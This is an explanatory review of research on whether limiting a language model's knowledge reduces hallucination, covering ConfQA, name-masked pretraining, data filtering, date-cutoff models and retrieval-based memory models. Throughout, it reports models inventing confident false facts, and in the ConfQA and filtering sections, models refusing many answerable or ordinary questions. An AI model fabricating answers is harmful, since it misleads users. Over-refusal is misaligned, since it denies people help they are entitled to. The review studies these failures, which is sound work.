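Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably show whether it knows the answer. In *ConfQA* (2025), a paper from Meta, Llama 3.1 70B was right only 33% of the time when it stated 80% confidence on CRAG, a test that mixes simple and multi-step factual questions. Within a model family, the smaller model was usually more confident. This suggests that knowing less does not by itself make a model less confident, which weakens the case for limiting a model's knowledge as a remedy.

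Meta's method trains the model to report when it is unsure of an answer. The researchers generated simple questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, each about a single attribute of a person, place or thing. Llama 3.1 70B answered them, and a larger model compared the answers with the database. The training examples kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I am unsure about the answer". The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 3,000 of these examples, with an added instruction to "answer only if you are confident".

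The table compares the trained model with the original model run without that instruction. It also shows how often the trained model gives false answers when the question comes without the instruction. All figures are percentages of all questions.

| Test | Right, original | Right, trained with instruction | False, original | False, trained without instruction | False, trained with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
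| DBpedia | 52.0 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 5.2 |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| CRAG | 58.7 | 39.4 | 25.7 | 23.4 | 4.4 |

Meta summarises this as a fall from 20–40% to under 5%, although the figure for DBpedia is slightly higher. Without the instruction, 15–25% of the trained model's answers were still false, according to Meta's summary. The instruction did little for the untrained model, whose rate of false answers on DBpedia stayed at 26%. The training seems to have taught the model to apply the instruction, including on tests it had not trained on.

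ConfQA does not deliberately remove knowledge, and the trained model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, hardly changed (82.7% before and 82.8% after). The model improved by guessing less. On DBpedia, the original model gave a false answer to 54% of the questions it did not get right, and the trained model to 8%. To justify the lost knowledge, limiting what a model knows would have to reduce false answers by more than this, since a developer can cut guessing this much without removing facts.

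The training also reduces the number of correct answers. On DBpedia, the model gave 20.8 fewer false answers per hundred questions and 20.5 fewer correct ones, so it lost about one correct answer for each false one it avoided. The trade-off was better on SimpleQA, with 33.8 fewer false answers and 15.1 fewer correct ones, but the model then declined 93% of the questions. A stricter method, which kept an answer in training only if the model also gave it consistently, cut false answers to 1.5% or less on all four tests, but the model then answered only 0.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

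Part of this loss comes from answers that the model could have given. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) let several models reply "unsure" and then blocked that reply. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on DBpedia questions about the most popular subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, and the other Llama and Qwen models gained less. Tao and colleagues also report that Llama 3 8B had the right answer among its five likeliest next words for 57.9% of DBpedia questions, although its top choice was right for only 17.2%. That comparison is less convincing, because any fragment of text counted as right if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer.

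Meta also used the response "I am unsure" to trigger a search. On SimpleQA, a system that searched only when the trained model was unsure got 77.2% of questions right and 11.5% wrong, close to the 78.1% and 10.5% of a system that searched for every question. On CRAG, it still answered 23.5% of questions falsely, compared with 25.7% for the original model without search. Meta attributes the small gain to questions that require reasoning over the search results. A model can correctly recognise that it does not know something and still answer falsely if it misreads the documents it finds.

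### Teaching answers that a model does not know

ConfQA's labels matter because the alternative, training a model on the correct answer to every question, can make guessing worse. In the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, hallucination eventually rose as the model trained on new facts. A plausible reason is that each unfamiliar fact trains the model to give a specific answer that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

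Meta's researchers ran a version of this test with the same questions, but used the correct answer as the label every time, even where the model had been wrong. False answers rose from 26.2% to 49.2% on DBpedia and from 35.2% to 68.4% on SimpleQA. Correct answers to new questions rose by only one percentage point on each. The model nearly stopped abstaining on DBpedia, where refusals fell from 26.8% to 2.8%.

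The unfamiliar facts may not have caused this result, because the training examples also contained no refusals and the model may have learned to answer every question. Another of Meta's variants gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers kept the "I am unsure" labels and mixed in 10,000 examples from a general training collection, false answers on DBpedia fell to 2.7%, although correct answers also fell, to 20.7%. The comparison is loose because much of that collection teaches a model to follow instructions rather than new facts.

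When a fine-tuning set is written for an ordinary model, more of its answers are unfamiliar to a model that has had facts withheld or removed. If a developer reuses that set unchanged, it may teach the limited model to guess more. ConfQA's procedure avoids this problem because it labels each question by whether the model being trained answers it correctly.

### Familiar subjects with missing facts

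Training a model to refuse also works much better when the subject is unfamiliar. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse on 1,000 of its unassociated errors and to keep 1,000 of its correct answers. On new examples, it refused 82% of the unassociated errors but only 28% of the associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so for subjects the model had learned about, it was no more likely to refuse when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

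Associated errors are concentrated among well-known subjects. Based on the shares Cheang and colleagues report, they made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects and about 29% for the most popular.

These results suggest that limiting a model's knowledge is more likely to reduce false answers if it removes the model's familiarity with the subject along with the fact, and may increase them if it removes only the fact. This is an inference, because the experiments compare subjects that a model already knows well or badly, and none removes a fact from a model. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer removes the answers to 100 questions and the refusal rates from Llama 3 8B carry over. The model would give 18 false answers if the subjects had also become unfamiliar, and 72 if they were still familiar.

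The four kinds of limit differ in how they affect a model's familiarity with names. Removing names from the training text should leave few that the model finds familiar. Deleting one fact about a famous person after training may leave the name as familiar as before, and the model would then be in the same position as Claude 3.5 Haiku when asked about Karpathy's papers. Limits on conversation memory don't change how familiar the model is with public names.

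A model also needs training that connects unfamiliarity to a refusal, as the Bielik models show. But *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar will more often decline questions about little-known people and places, including questions it could have answered.

When a limit on a model's knowledge leaves a name familiar, a developer could try to add the missing refusals directly, for instance with refusal training after unlearning. In the closest available test, Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse on associated errors, and it still refused only 33% of new ones.

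## Training a model on text with the names removed

For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Potsdam, built several pairs of models of the same size and design. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the names removed.

### From names to placeholders and back

In the sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles", a separate program that recognises names first labels "Leonardo DiCaprio" as a person and "Los Angeles" as a geopolitical entity (GPE), meaning a country, state or city. Software then replaces each name with a placeholder that shows only its type, which gives "PERSON442 was born in GPE861". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still follow who did what. The software assigns placeholders independently in each document, which stops the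 model from collecting facts about PERSON442 across documents.

The model trains on this text in the usual way, by predicting what comes next. When a user asks "Where was Leonardo DiCaprio born?", the software changes the question to "Where was PERSON442 born?" and replaces the names in any accompanying passage too. The model finds "PERSON442 was born in GPE861" in the passage and answers "GPE861". The software then changes the answer back to "Los Angeles".

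The procedure covers eleven types of name, including organisations, products, historical events and the titles of books and songs. It keeps dates, sums of money and other numbers, because Cohen and colleagues expected the text to lose too much of its meaning without them. It also keeps pronouns and descriptions such as "the 44th President". In 50 documents that the researchers checked by hand, the recogniser had caught about 87% of the names.

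### How much the models forgot to learn

The researchers trained pairs of models in five sizes, from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia and news articles. They also trained 1.7-billion-parameter pairs on 10 and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. These are small amounts, and the paper leaves open whether the results would hold for models trained on trillions of tokens. Because the models had seen so little text, the researchers fine-tuned each one on a test's training questions before giving it the test.

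Removing names eliminated most of the factual recall. On LAMA, a test in which the model completes factual statements, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens got 33.8% right without a source, and its counterpart trained on text with the names removed got 3.7%. On closed-book questions from SQuAD, a test normally given with Wikipedia passages, the scores were 27.5% and 1.9%.

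Accuracy fell further as more names were removed. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the least training, average closed-book accuracy on these two tests was 34.1% with all the names left in, 20.9% with half of the recognised names hidden, 9.0% with three quarters hidden and 2.9% with all of them hidden. Language ability did not decline in the same way. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a knowledgeless model averaged 65.8 and its ordinary counterpart 64.4.

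Some of the fall in recall could come from the test itself, because a model can't recall anything about DiCaprio if he appears in the question only as PERSON442. The paper lists the same 2.9% for a knowledgeless model that received real names, which would rule out this explanation. But its discussion of that experiment covers only the other scores, so the 2.9% may have been carried over from the original result rather than measured again.

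### Questions without a source

The model answered 3.7% of the closed-book questions correctly, but it may have declined all the others, invented answers to all of them, or done some of each. Neither the main text nor the appendices of *Knowledgeless Language Models* report how many it declined, because the closed-book tests measured only accuracy. The paper reports abstention only for models that had evidence or could search for it.

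By the earlier accounting, the comparison depends heavily on how often each model declined to answer, which is the missing number. If the ordinary model answered every LAMA question, it gave 66.2 false answers per hundred. The knowledgeless model lacks the answers to 96.3 questions per hundred, so it would give fewer false answers only if it declined more than about 31% of those questions.

The pipeline makes some invented names easy to catch. If the model answers the DiCaprio question without a passage and produces "GPE12", the software has no name to restore, because GPE12 did not appear in the question. The user would see an obvious failure instead of a plausible wrong city. Invented dates and numbers don't produce this kind of visible failure. A model asked when PERSON442 was born was trained on many birth dates and can produce one in the normal format, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai.

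Familiarity can't show whether the model has information about a person either. Placeholders appeared constantly in the training text, so PERSON442 looks as familiar as any other placeholder, whether it stands for a famous actor or an unknown person. A developer could get around this with a fixed rule that the system never answers a question about a named thing unless it has a passage to draw on. The rule would work even if the model couldn't assess its own knowledge, but it would also keep the system from using the few facts the model did learn.

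The paper's printed examples suggest that the model doesn't always decline to answer when it lacks the necessary information. One comes from FEVER, a test in which a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The claim was that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The software replaced "Jack Dawson" with PERSON286 in the evidence but left "Jack" unchanged in the claim, so nothing in the printed text connected the two. The knowledgeless model still answered "True", which happens to be correct.

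Another question was whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The software had replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195, so the question no longer identified the device, but the model still answered "No" with 61% confidence. It did better on a claim that Taylor Swift had written a song about artificial intelligence. It had no evidence either way and answered "Not Enough Information", while the ordinary model answered "False". A few chosen examples can't establish a rate, but two of these correct answers look like guesses.

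### Answers with a source at hand

The evidence in favour of removing names comes from questions with a passage attached. In the 1.7-billion-parameter pair with the most training, the knowledgeless model was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.076 against 0.104 for the ordinary model. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.768.

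Cohen and colleagues then let the models abstain on LAMA when their confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers set for each model using separate questions. The models must have had passages for this test, because the knowledgeless ones got far more answers right than they did closed-book. The paper reports precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) and recall. If recall is the share of all questions answered correctly, the results imply that the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 33.7 false answers and 29.5 correct ones per hundred questions, while the knowledgeless model of the same size gave 19.7 false answers and 33.9 correct ones.

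The researchers also trained both kinds of model to abstain, much as Meta did in ConfQA. By the same calculation, this reduced false answers to 24.9 per hundred for the ordinary model and 10.1 for the knowledgeless one. The paper's text gives average F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 29.0 and 23.2, but its table gives 34.1 and 28.0. The figures in the text match the average of only three of the five pairs. The difference between the two kinds of model is about six points either way.

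In more realistic tests, the models had to work with whatever a Wikipedia search returned. In one version, the software supplied five passages for every question, and in the other, the model decided whether to search. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 10 billion tokens. Natural Questions and TriviaQA consist of general factual questions.

| Test | Model | Score, passages supplied | Abstained, passages supplied (%) | Searched, own choice (%) | Unsupported answers, own choice (%) |
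|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 35.7 | 11 | 41 | 21.5 |
| Natural Questions | Knowledgeless | 44.9 | 19 | 56 | 13.2 |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 52.8 | 10 | 38 | 18.7 |
| TriviaQA | Knowledgeless | 63.4 | 17 | 49 | 11.4 |
| FEVER | Ordinary | 79.6 | 13 | 34 | 14.9 |
| FEVER | Knowledgeless | 84.2 | 20 | 47 | 8.6 |

The knowledgeless model abstained more often than the ordinary model but still scored higher. The relative gain was 26% on Natural Questions, 20% on TriviaQA and 6% on FEVER, so the paper's claim of 20–25% gains across all the tests holds only for the first two. When the search failed to return the passage with the answer, the knowledgeless model scored 62.7 and the ordinary model scored 54.3.

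The paper comes closest to testing the proposed remedy in its experiments with a search tool. The knowledgeless model searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers on all three tests. But a model with almost no stored facts should need to search for nearly every factual question, and this one searched for only 56% of the questions in Natural Questions. The paper doesn't report how often it abstained or answered without searching on the other 44%.

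With the search tool, the model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, and nearly all of its correct answers must have come from searches. If that score covers all questions, the model was right about four times in five when it searched. Yet it also scored 44.9 when the same search method supplied passages for every question. Either the model searched on almost exactly the questions where searching would help, or the first score excludes some questions.

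### Is missing knowledge the cause?

The measure of confidence favours the knowledgeless model. Cohen and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to the first token of its answer. A placeholder is a single token, so for the knowledgeless model this probability usually covers the whole name. An ordinary model's first token may be only "San", and the model can give "San" a probability of 90% while it is undecided between San Diego and San Francisco. Some of the difference in calibration may come from how the two models' answers are divided into tokens. Cohen and colleagues also measured confidence after fine-tuning, on questions that came with a passage, so their results don't show how confident the model would be without a source.

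To test whether any disruption of the training text would produce the same gains, the researchers trained more models on text with random tokens hidden, with longer stretches hidden, or with each name replaced by a random name of the same type. The results below are for 10 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Natural Questions score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.7 | 0.115 |
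| Random tokens hidden | 36.9 | 0.109 |
| Longer stretches hidden | 37.5 | 0.107 |
| Names shuffled | 38.1 | 0.104 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 44.9 | 0.083 |

Hiding random tokens does little, so the gains are unlikely to come from noisy training text in general. In a separate comparison, random hiding left most of the model's knowledge in place, with closed-book accuracy of 28.7%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary text.

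Shuffling names is more informative, because it should also prevent a model from linking true facts to the right names. If missing knowledge were the main cause of the improvement, a model trained on shuffled names should gain nearly as much as one trained on placeholders. It gained only about a third as much in calibration and a quarter as much on Natural Questions. This may be because shuffling does more damage. If the software picks a new name at each mention, the model can no longer follow a person through a document, and it may also learn false facts. The paper doesn't report the shuffled model's closed-book accuracy, so how much it knew is unclear. A fairer comparison would replace each name with one made-up but ordinary-looking name throughout a document.

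Hiding the names when the model answers could also explain part of the effect. The passage then contains only a few placeholders of the right type, which makes the answer easier to pick out, and misleading associations with famous names can't interfere. When the researchers gave a knowledgeless model FEVER claims with the real names, its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6. It still scored higher than the ordinary models in the main results, which scored between 82.7 and 87.5, but the drop removed roughly two fifths to two thirds of its lead. The drop somewhat overstates the benefit of hiding names, because the model had trained only on placeholders and had hardly seen text with real names.

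In the same experiment, scores on four other tests changed little, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The knowledgeless model scored 69.2% on a test of common sense, while no knowledgeless model in the main results scored above 48.3%. It scored 54.7% on a test of detecting hallucinations, while even the smallest knowledgeless model in the main results reached 61.2%.

None of the experiments gave an ordinary model questions and passages with the names hidden. If an ordinary model fine-tuned on such text did as well as the knowledgeless one, developers could get the benefit without removing any knowledge. The paper gives fairly good evidence that the whole procedure makes small models read more carefully, but much weaker evidence that their lack of knowledge is the reason.

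### Models that never studied a subject

Another way to create ignorance is to remove a whole subject from the training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes what models trained this way say when asked about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested whether developers can keep dangerous abilities out of a model, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

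The first filter dropped every document that a classifier judged to be medical. The other two worked on individual tokens, so they could filter out a sentence on vaccines and keep the rest of a page about farming. One, called removal, replaced each medical token with a neutral marker. With the other, called loss masking, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them.

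Rathi and Radford then trained their largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. The models trained with tokens filtered out gave far fewer correct answers than a model trained on everything. The drop is given as tenfold in the paper's text and up to twentyfold in a figure caption. The filtered models also scored close to chance on multiple-choice medical exams.

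The wrong answers came in several forms. Some had nothing to do with the question, and others got stuck repeating a word, as one about bone cysts did with "bacteria". Others were fluent but false. Asked about dry lips, one model wrote that they can be a symptom of cancer and heart disease. Rathi and Radford do not count how often each form occurred, but none of the forms they describe is an admission of ignorance. The chat training had taught the models to respond to requests in general, and they still responded to questions about a subject they had not been trained on.

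This is evidence against the simplest version of the remedy, in which ignorance alone makes a model cautious. It also bears on the idea that partial knowledge is worse than none. A model with almost no medical knowledge should be in the same position as the small model that knows no Māori, yet these models answered anyway. They still had the general form of a health answer (a symptom, then a list of conditions), which was enough to produce one. Models this small also write poorly, which probably explains much of the repetition but not the fluent false answers.

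Rathi and Radford got more encouraging results from a second experiment, in which they trained the same chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests as before, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

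Rathi and Radford suggest that the training works by teaching the model to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. Their other results fit this explanation. A probe could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. It did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, presumably because both were equally unfamiliar to the filtered models. A model can therefore detect an unfamiliar subject, as it can an unfamiliar name, and refusal training can teach it to refuse in response. The filtering method also matters, since removing documents made the refusals less accurate.

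The topic of a question triggers these refusals, whether or not the model knows the answer. The unfiltered model knew some medicine and received the same training. This may matter little for reducing false answers when the model lacks an entire subject, because refusing every question about that subject will usually be right. Refusing correctly would be harder if the gaps were scattered through a subject the model otherwise knows, and the experiment did not include such gaps.

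Most other work on filtering measures only whether the knowledge is gone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, removed documents about biological threats and judged the resulting models by their scores on knowledge tests.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

A model trained only on old text has no information about later events, so its developers can test how it answers questions about them. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and similar models 1,744 questions of the form "Do you know about the following event?" and told the models to explain the event and give its year if they did. Two thirds of the questions were about events after 1913.

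The wording makes it easy for a model to say no, so this could have been an excellent test of false answers if the grading had separated them from admissions of ignorance. The grader gave credit only for real knowledge. Its instructions gave vague, wrong or invented answers a zero, and a plain "no" would also have scored zero. Even under the more lenient of two standards, less than 1% of the answers about events after a model's cutoff contained correct information beyond what the question had supplied. The rest could be honest admissions, inventions or any mixture of the two.

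The models do assign lower probability to descriptions of unfamiliar events. Luo and colleagues measured this with short descriptions of events and their years. For one chat version of TypewriterLM, average improbability rose from 1.23 bits per byte for events before the cutoff to 1.62 for later ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar rise in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Neither group tested whether this higher improbability makes a model more likely to admit ignorance.

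The chat training of these models gives little reason to expect them to make fewer confident false statements. Luo and colleagues built every response in their training set from passages in old books and records, which contain answers far more often than admissions of ignorance. Levine and colleagues used letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how well the model followed instructions. If such ratings count "I don't know" as a failure to help, they reward guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

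Both groups print some answers about later events, chosen because they revealed leaks in the filtering. For example, a journal founded before 1913 may have passed the date filter along with its later volumes. TypewriterLM gave 27 November 1918 as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic. The correct date is 28 October, and the passage that Luo and colleagues identified as the probable source gives 18 October. An early version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, but it gave 1937 as the end of his presidency, eight years too early, and dated two 1933 laws to 1935.

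The developers present these answers as evidence of knowledge the models should not have had. The answers are also confident false statements, which a model with no trace of the events would have been less likely to make in this form. The leaked fragments supplied a real country, president and law, and the model filled in the rest. Any filter of this size will miss some text, just as Cohen and colleagues missed 13% of names. A developer who tries to withhold facts from a model therefore usually leaves it with a little knowledge of them.

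## Moving facts from the model into a database

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy proposed removing much of the memorised knowledge from language models and keeping what he called the "cognitive core", the ability to reason and solve problems. The model would look up facts when it needed them. His main argument was that models rely too much on what they have memorised and would reason better with less of it. He also expected such a model to know when it lacks a fact and has to look it up. This is a separate claim, because a model could reason better without its memorised facts and still invent a birthday when a search finds nothing.

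In the closest experiments, researchers at Cornell University trained small models to look up facts instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) calls these limited memory language models, or LMLMs. An earlier version, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), called them "large memory" models.

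### How a lookup replaces a memorised fact

An LMLM's database stores each fact in three parts: an entity, a relation and a value. For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the entity is Napoleon, the relation is birth date and the value is August 15, 1769. To find facts at scale, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark them in a small sample of documents. They then trained a smaller model on those examples and used it to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

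The same process inserts a lookup into the training text just before each fact. The example becomes "Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date; result: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769". The model learns to predict this text token by token, but the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, leaves out the result inside the brackets. The model still learns to write the query and the date after the brackets. Because it can copy that date from the result, training does little to make it memorise the date.

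When the trained model writes a biography and reaches "Napoleon was born on", it writes a database query and pauses. Software runs it and inserts the result, and the model continues with the date.

### How much the lookups help

Zhao and colleagues trained a 382-million-parameter LMLM and an ordinary model of the same size on the same Wikipedia articles, then had both write biographies of 100 people. They scored the biographies with FactScore, which splits a text into claims and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. The ordinary model scored 14.0 and the LMLM 31.9. Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0. To encourage lookups in this test, the researchers raised the probability that the LMLM would start one.

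A score of 31.9 means about two thirds of the claims had no support. The earlier version of the paper also reports the number of claims per biography and the scores without FactScore's penalty for short texts. Based on these figures, the ordinary model made roughly 5 supported and 27 unsupported claims per biography, and the LMLM made roughly 11 and 23. The lookups doubled the number of supported claims but removed only about one in six unsupported claims. Some unsupported claims may be true, but a reader can't tell which.

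The experiment does not support Karpathy's claim about reasoning. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the two models averaged 37.7 and 37.8, compared with 30.7 for guessing. Models this small may be too weak to show a benefit.

Zhao and colleagues also compared an LMLM with ordinary retrieval, in which software finds four relevant Wikipedia passages and puts them before the question. The models had 355 million parameters. On biographies, GPT-2 scored 15.2 alone and 20.1 with the passages, and the LMLM scored 23.9. The LMLM also did better on PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects, answering 52.0% correctly against 37.5% for GPT-2 with passages. Ordinary retrieval did better on T-REx, a test of completing factual sentences (75.8% against 58.7%), probably because those sentences come from Wikipedia and the search finds them word for word. The comparison is uneven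 because the LMLM had trained on Wikipedia, while GPT-2 had trained on other web pages.

### When the database has no record

A database has a clear advantage over a model's weights because software can detect a failed lookup. Zhao and colleagues count this among the benefits of their design. This advantage reduces false answers only if the software correctly recognises that the record is missing and the system then tells the user.

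Recognising a missing record is difficult because queries and records rarely use identical words. A query for "Napoleon, birthday" should find the record "Napoleon, birth date". The software converts the query and the records into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. It selects the most similar record but rejects it if the similarity is below 0.6.

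If the record of Napoleon's birth date is missing, the most similar record might be Mozart's birth date or the name of Napoleon's mother. If Mozart's date passes the similarity threshold, the model receives a real date in the right format and will probably give it as Napoleon's. A higher threshold would block more of these wrong matches, but it would also reject more correct records that are worded differently from the question.

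In another experiment, the researchers restricted the LMLM to queries that exist in the database. This prevents failed lookups, but it also removes the signal that a record is missing, because the model has to query a different record instead. The LMLM's biography score fell from 31.9 to 23.5.

The software handles a rejected match differently in each test. In the biography test, it inserts the word "unknown" and the model continues from there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the model for this. The model might copy "unknown" into the sentence, which would at least be a crude sign that the fact is missing, or it might write a plausible date. On T-REx, the software drops the failed lookup and the model completes the sentence from its weights, which amounts to guessing.

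The earlier version includes biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura in which the models gave dates that the database had not returned. When the 382-million-parameter LMLM looked up the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, instead of a year. The model then wrote that he joined in 2013. A smaller LMLM got the same result from a similar query and wrote July 2015. At least one of these dates must be wrong. The larger model also wrote, without looking anything up, that Itakura had played baseball as a boy until an exhibition match made him decide to become a footballer.

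Deliberately deleting a record creates the same situation. Zhao and colleagues present deletion as a clean way to make a model forget. After they deleted the records of some fictional authors, a statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never trained on them. Passing this test doesn't show that the model responds that it doesn't know, because a model that has never encountered an author may also invent answers about them.

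A developer could program the system to print "no record found" instead of the model's text whenever a lookup fails. But this rule would not catch wrong matches or claims the model makes without a lookup, and Itakura's biography contains both.

### Better lookups, but still no admission of ignorance

Two systems from 2026 improve on this design. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of wording queries. When the model is about to state a fact, the software searches the database with the model's hidden state instead of a written query such as "Napoleon, birth date". The database holds short phrases from the original text, about 240 million of them from Wikipedia, instead of three-part records.

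Retrieval improved considerably. In a biography test covering 183 people, a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM scored 34.2, against 22.9 for a rebuilt LMLM of the same size and 10.0 for an ordinary model. A version of Co-LMLM trained on more varied web text answered 21.7% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised edition of SimpleQA. Feldman and colleagues note that this is similar to GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the test is designed to measure what models know without a source, and Co-LMLM used a database.

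When no phrase reaches Co-LMLM's similarity threshold of 0.7, the model answers from its weights. Feldman and colleagues treat this as a benefit because it lets the model answer questions that the database doesn't cover. They report only the share of correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, although SimpleQA's grading separates wrong answers from declined ones. The other 78% could be false answers, refusals or a mixture.

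Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the model's answers on PopQA and found 45 errors. In 32 of these, the database returned something that did not contain the answer. In 12, the model never looked up the fact it needed, and in one it had the right answer but did not use it. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward. At least five books have that title, and the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer, then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine.

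A rule that reports failed lookups would miss most of these errors, because the lookups returned something. Requiring a lookup before every answer helps only a little. On the full set of 1,399 questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) trains existing Qwen 3 models, which keep the knowledge they have memorised, to query an existing knowledge base. In a random 10% of the training lookups, it replaces the result with a failure marker. This is meant to teach the model to fall back on its own memory when a record is missing, rather than report that it has found nothing.

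To measure how much the knowledge base contributes, Crespin and colleagues made every lookup fail. The table shows the results for biographies. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Lookups | Claims per biography | Supported (%) | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Working | 40.5 | 53.0 | 19 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | All failing | 40.0 | 23.2 | 31 |
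| 8 billion parameters | Working | 39.4 | 57.3 | 17 |
| 8 billion parameters | All failing | 38.9 | 35.9 | 25 |

Even with an explicit signal that a fact was missing, the models made almost as many claims when every lookup failed as when the lookups worked. They filled the gaps with claims that were more often unsupported. This is the most direct evidence on failed lookups in any of these papers, although the models were trained to respond this way.

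Both papers count correct answers or supported claims, but neither counts admissions of ignorance. The closest measure of abstention in either is the number of claims per biography. A developer could adapt KARLA's method by following each failed lookup in the training text with a statement that the database has no record, much as Meta's researchers trained their model to answer "I am unsure". Systems that search records of past conversations need a similar response when they find nothing.

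### Less memory or more evidence?

An LMLM has memorised fewer facts than an ordinary model, and it can consult a database. Either difference could explain its higher scores. Zhao and colleagues trained a series of models, moving a larger share of the facts to the database each time, and the biography score rose with that share. But each step both removed memorised facts and added retrievable ones, so we can't tell from this result which change mattered.

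Feldman and colleagues' tests separate the two somewhat better. The table compares their 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same web text. In the second row, the software blocks every lookup. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Source | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
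| Co-LMLM | None | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary | Wikipedia passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | – |
| Co-LMLM | Database | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM | Database and passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | – |

Most of the improvement seems to come from having a source to consult. Giving the ordinary model Wikipedia passages raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from 1.3% to 15.3% without removing anything it had memorised. With the passages, it also did better on TriviaQA than Co-LMLM did with its database. KARLA's results suggest the same, since its smallest model's score on biographies rose from 22.8 to 53.0 while the model kept its memorised knowledge.

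One result in the first two rows favours limiting memory. Without a source, Co-LMLM answered only half as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the ordinary model, but a larger share of the claims in its biographies was supported. The same happened with two pairs of models trained only on Wikipedia, which scored 18.0 against 10.4 and 18.7 against 10.0. A model that has memorised less may therefore make fewer unsupported claims even without a database.

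These results have other possible explanations. They don't include the number of claims, and a biography that makes fewer or vaguer claims can score higher. The software also stopped Co-LMLM from making lookups it had learned to make, so its behaviour may be poor evidence of how a model trained to work without a database would behave. The older LMLMs don't show a consistent effect. With the database switched off, two of the four scored higher than their ordinary counterparts on biographies and two scored lower, and the averages were almost identical.

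LMLMs also memorise much of what they are meant to leave to the database. With its database switched off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these answers may be easy guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, so experiments with LMLMs test the effect of only a moderate reduction in memory.

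An experimenter could isolate the effect of having memorised less by training two models on the same text with the same lookups, but leaving the returned values out of the training loss for one of them. Both models would learn to query the database, but only the model trained on the returned values would also memorise them. The experimenter would then connect both models to the same database, remove some records and count how often each model answers correctly, answers falsely or declines.

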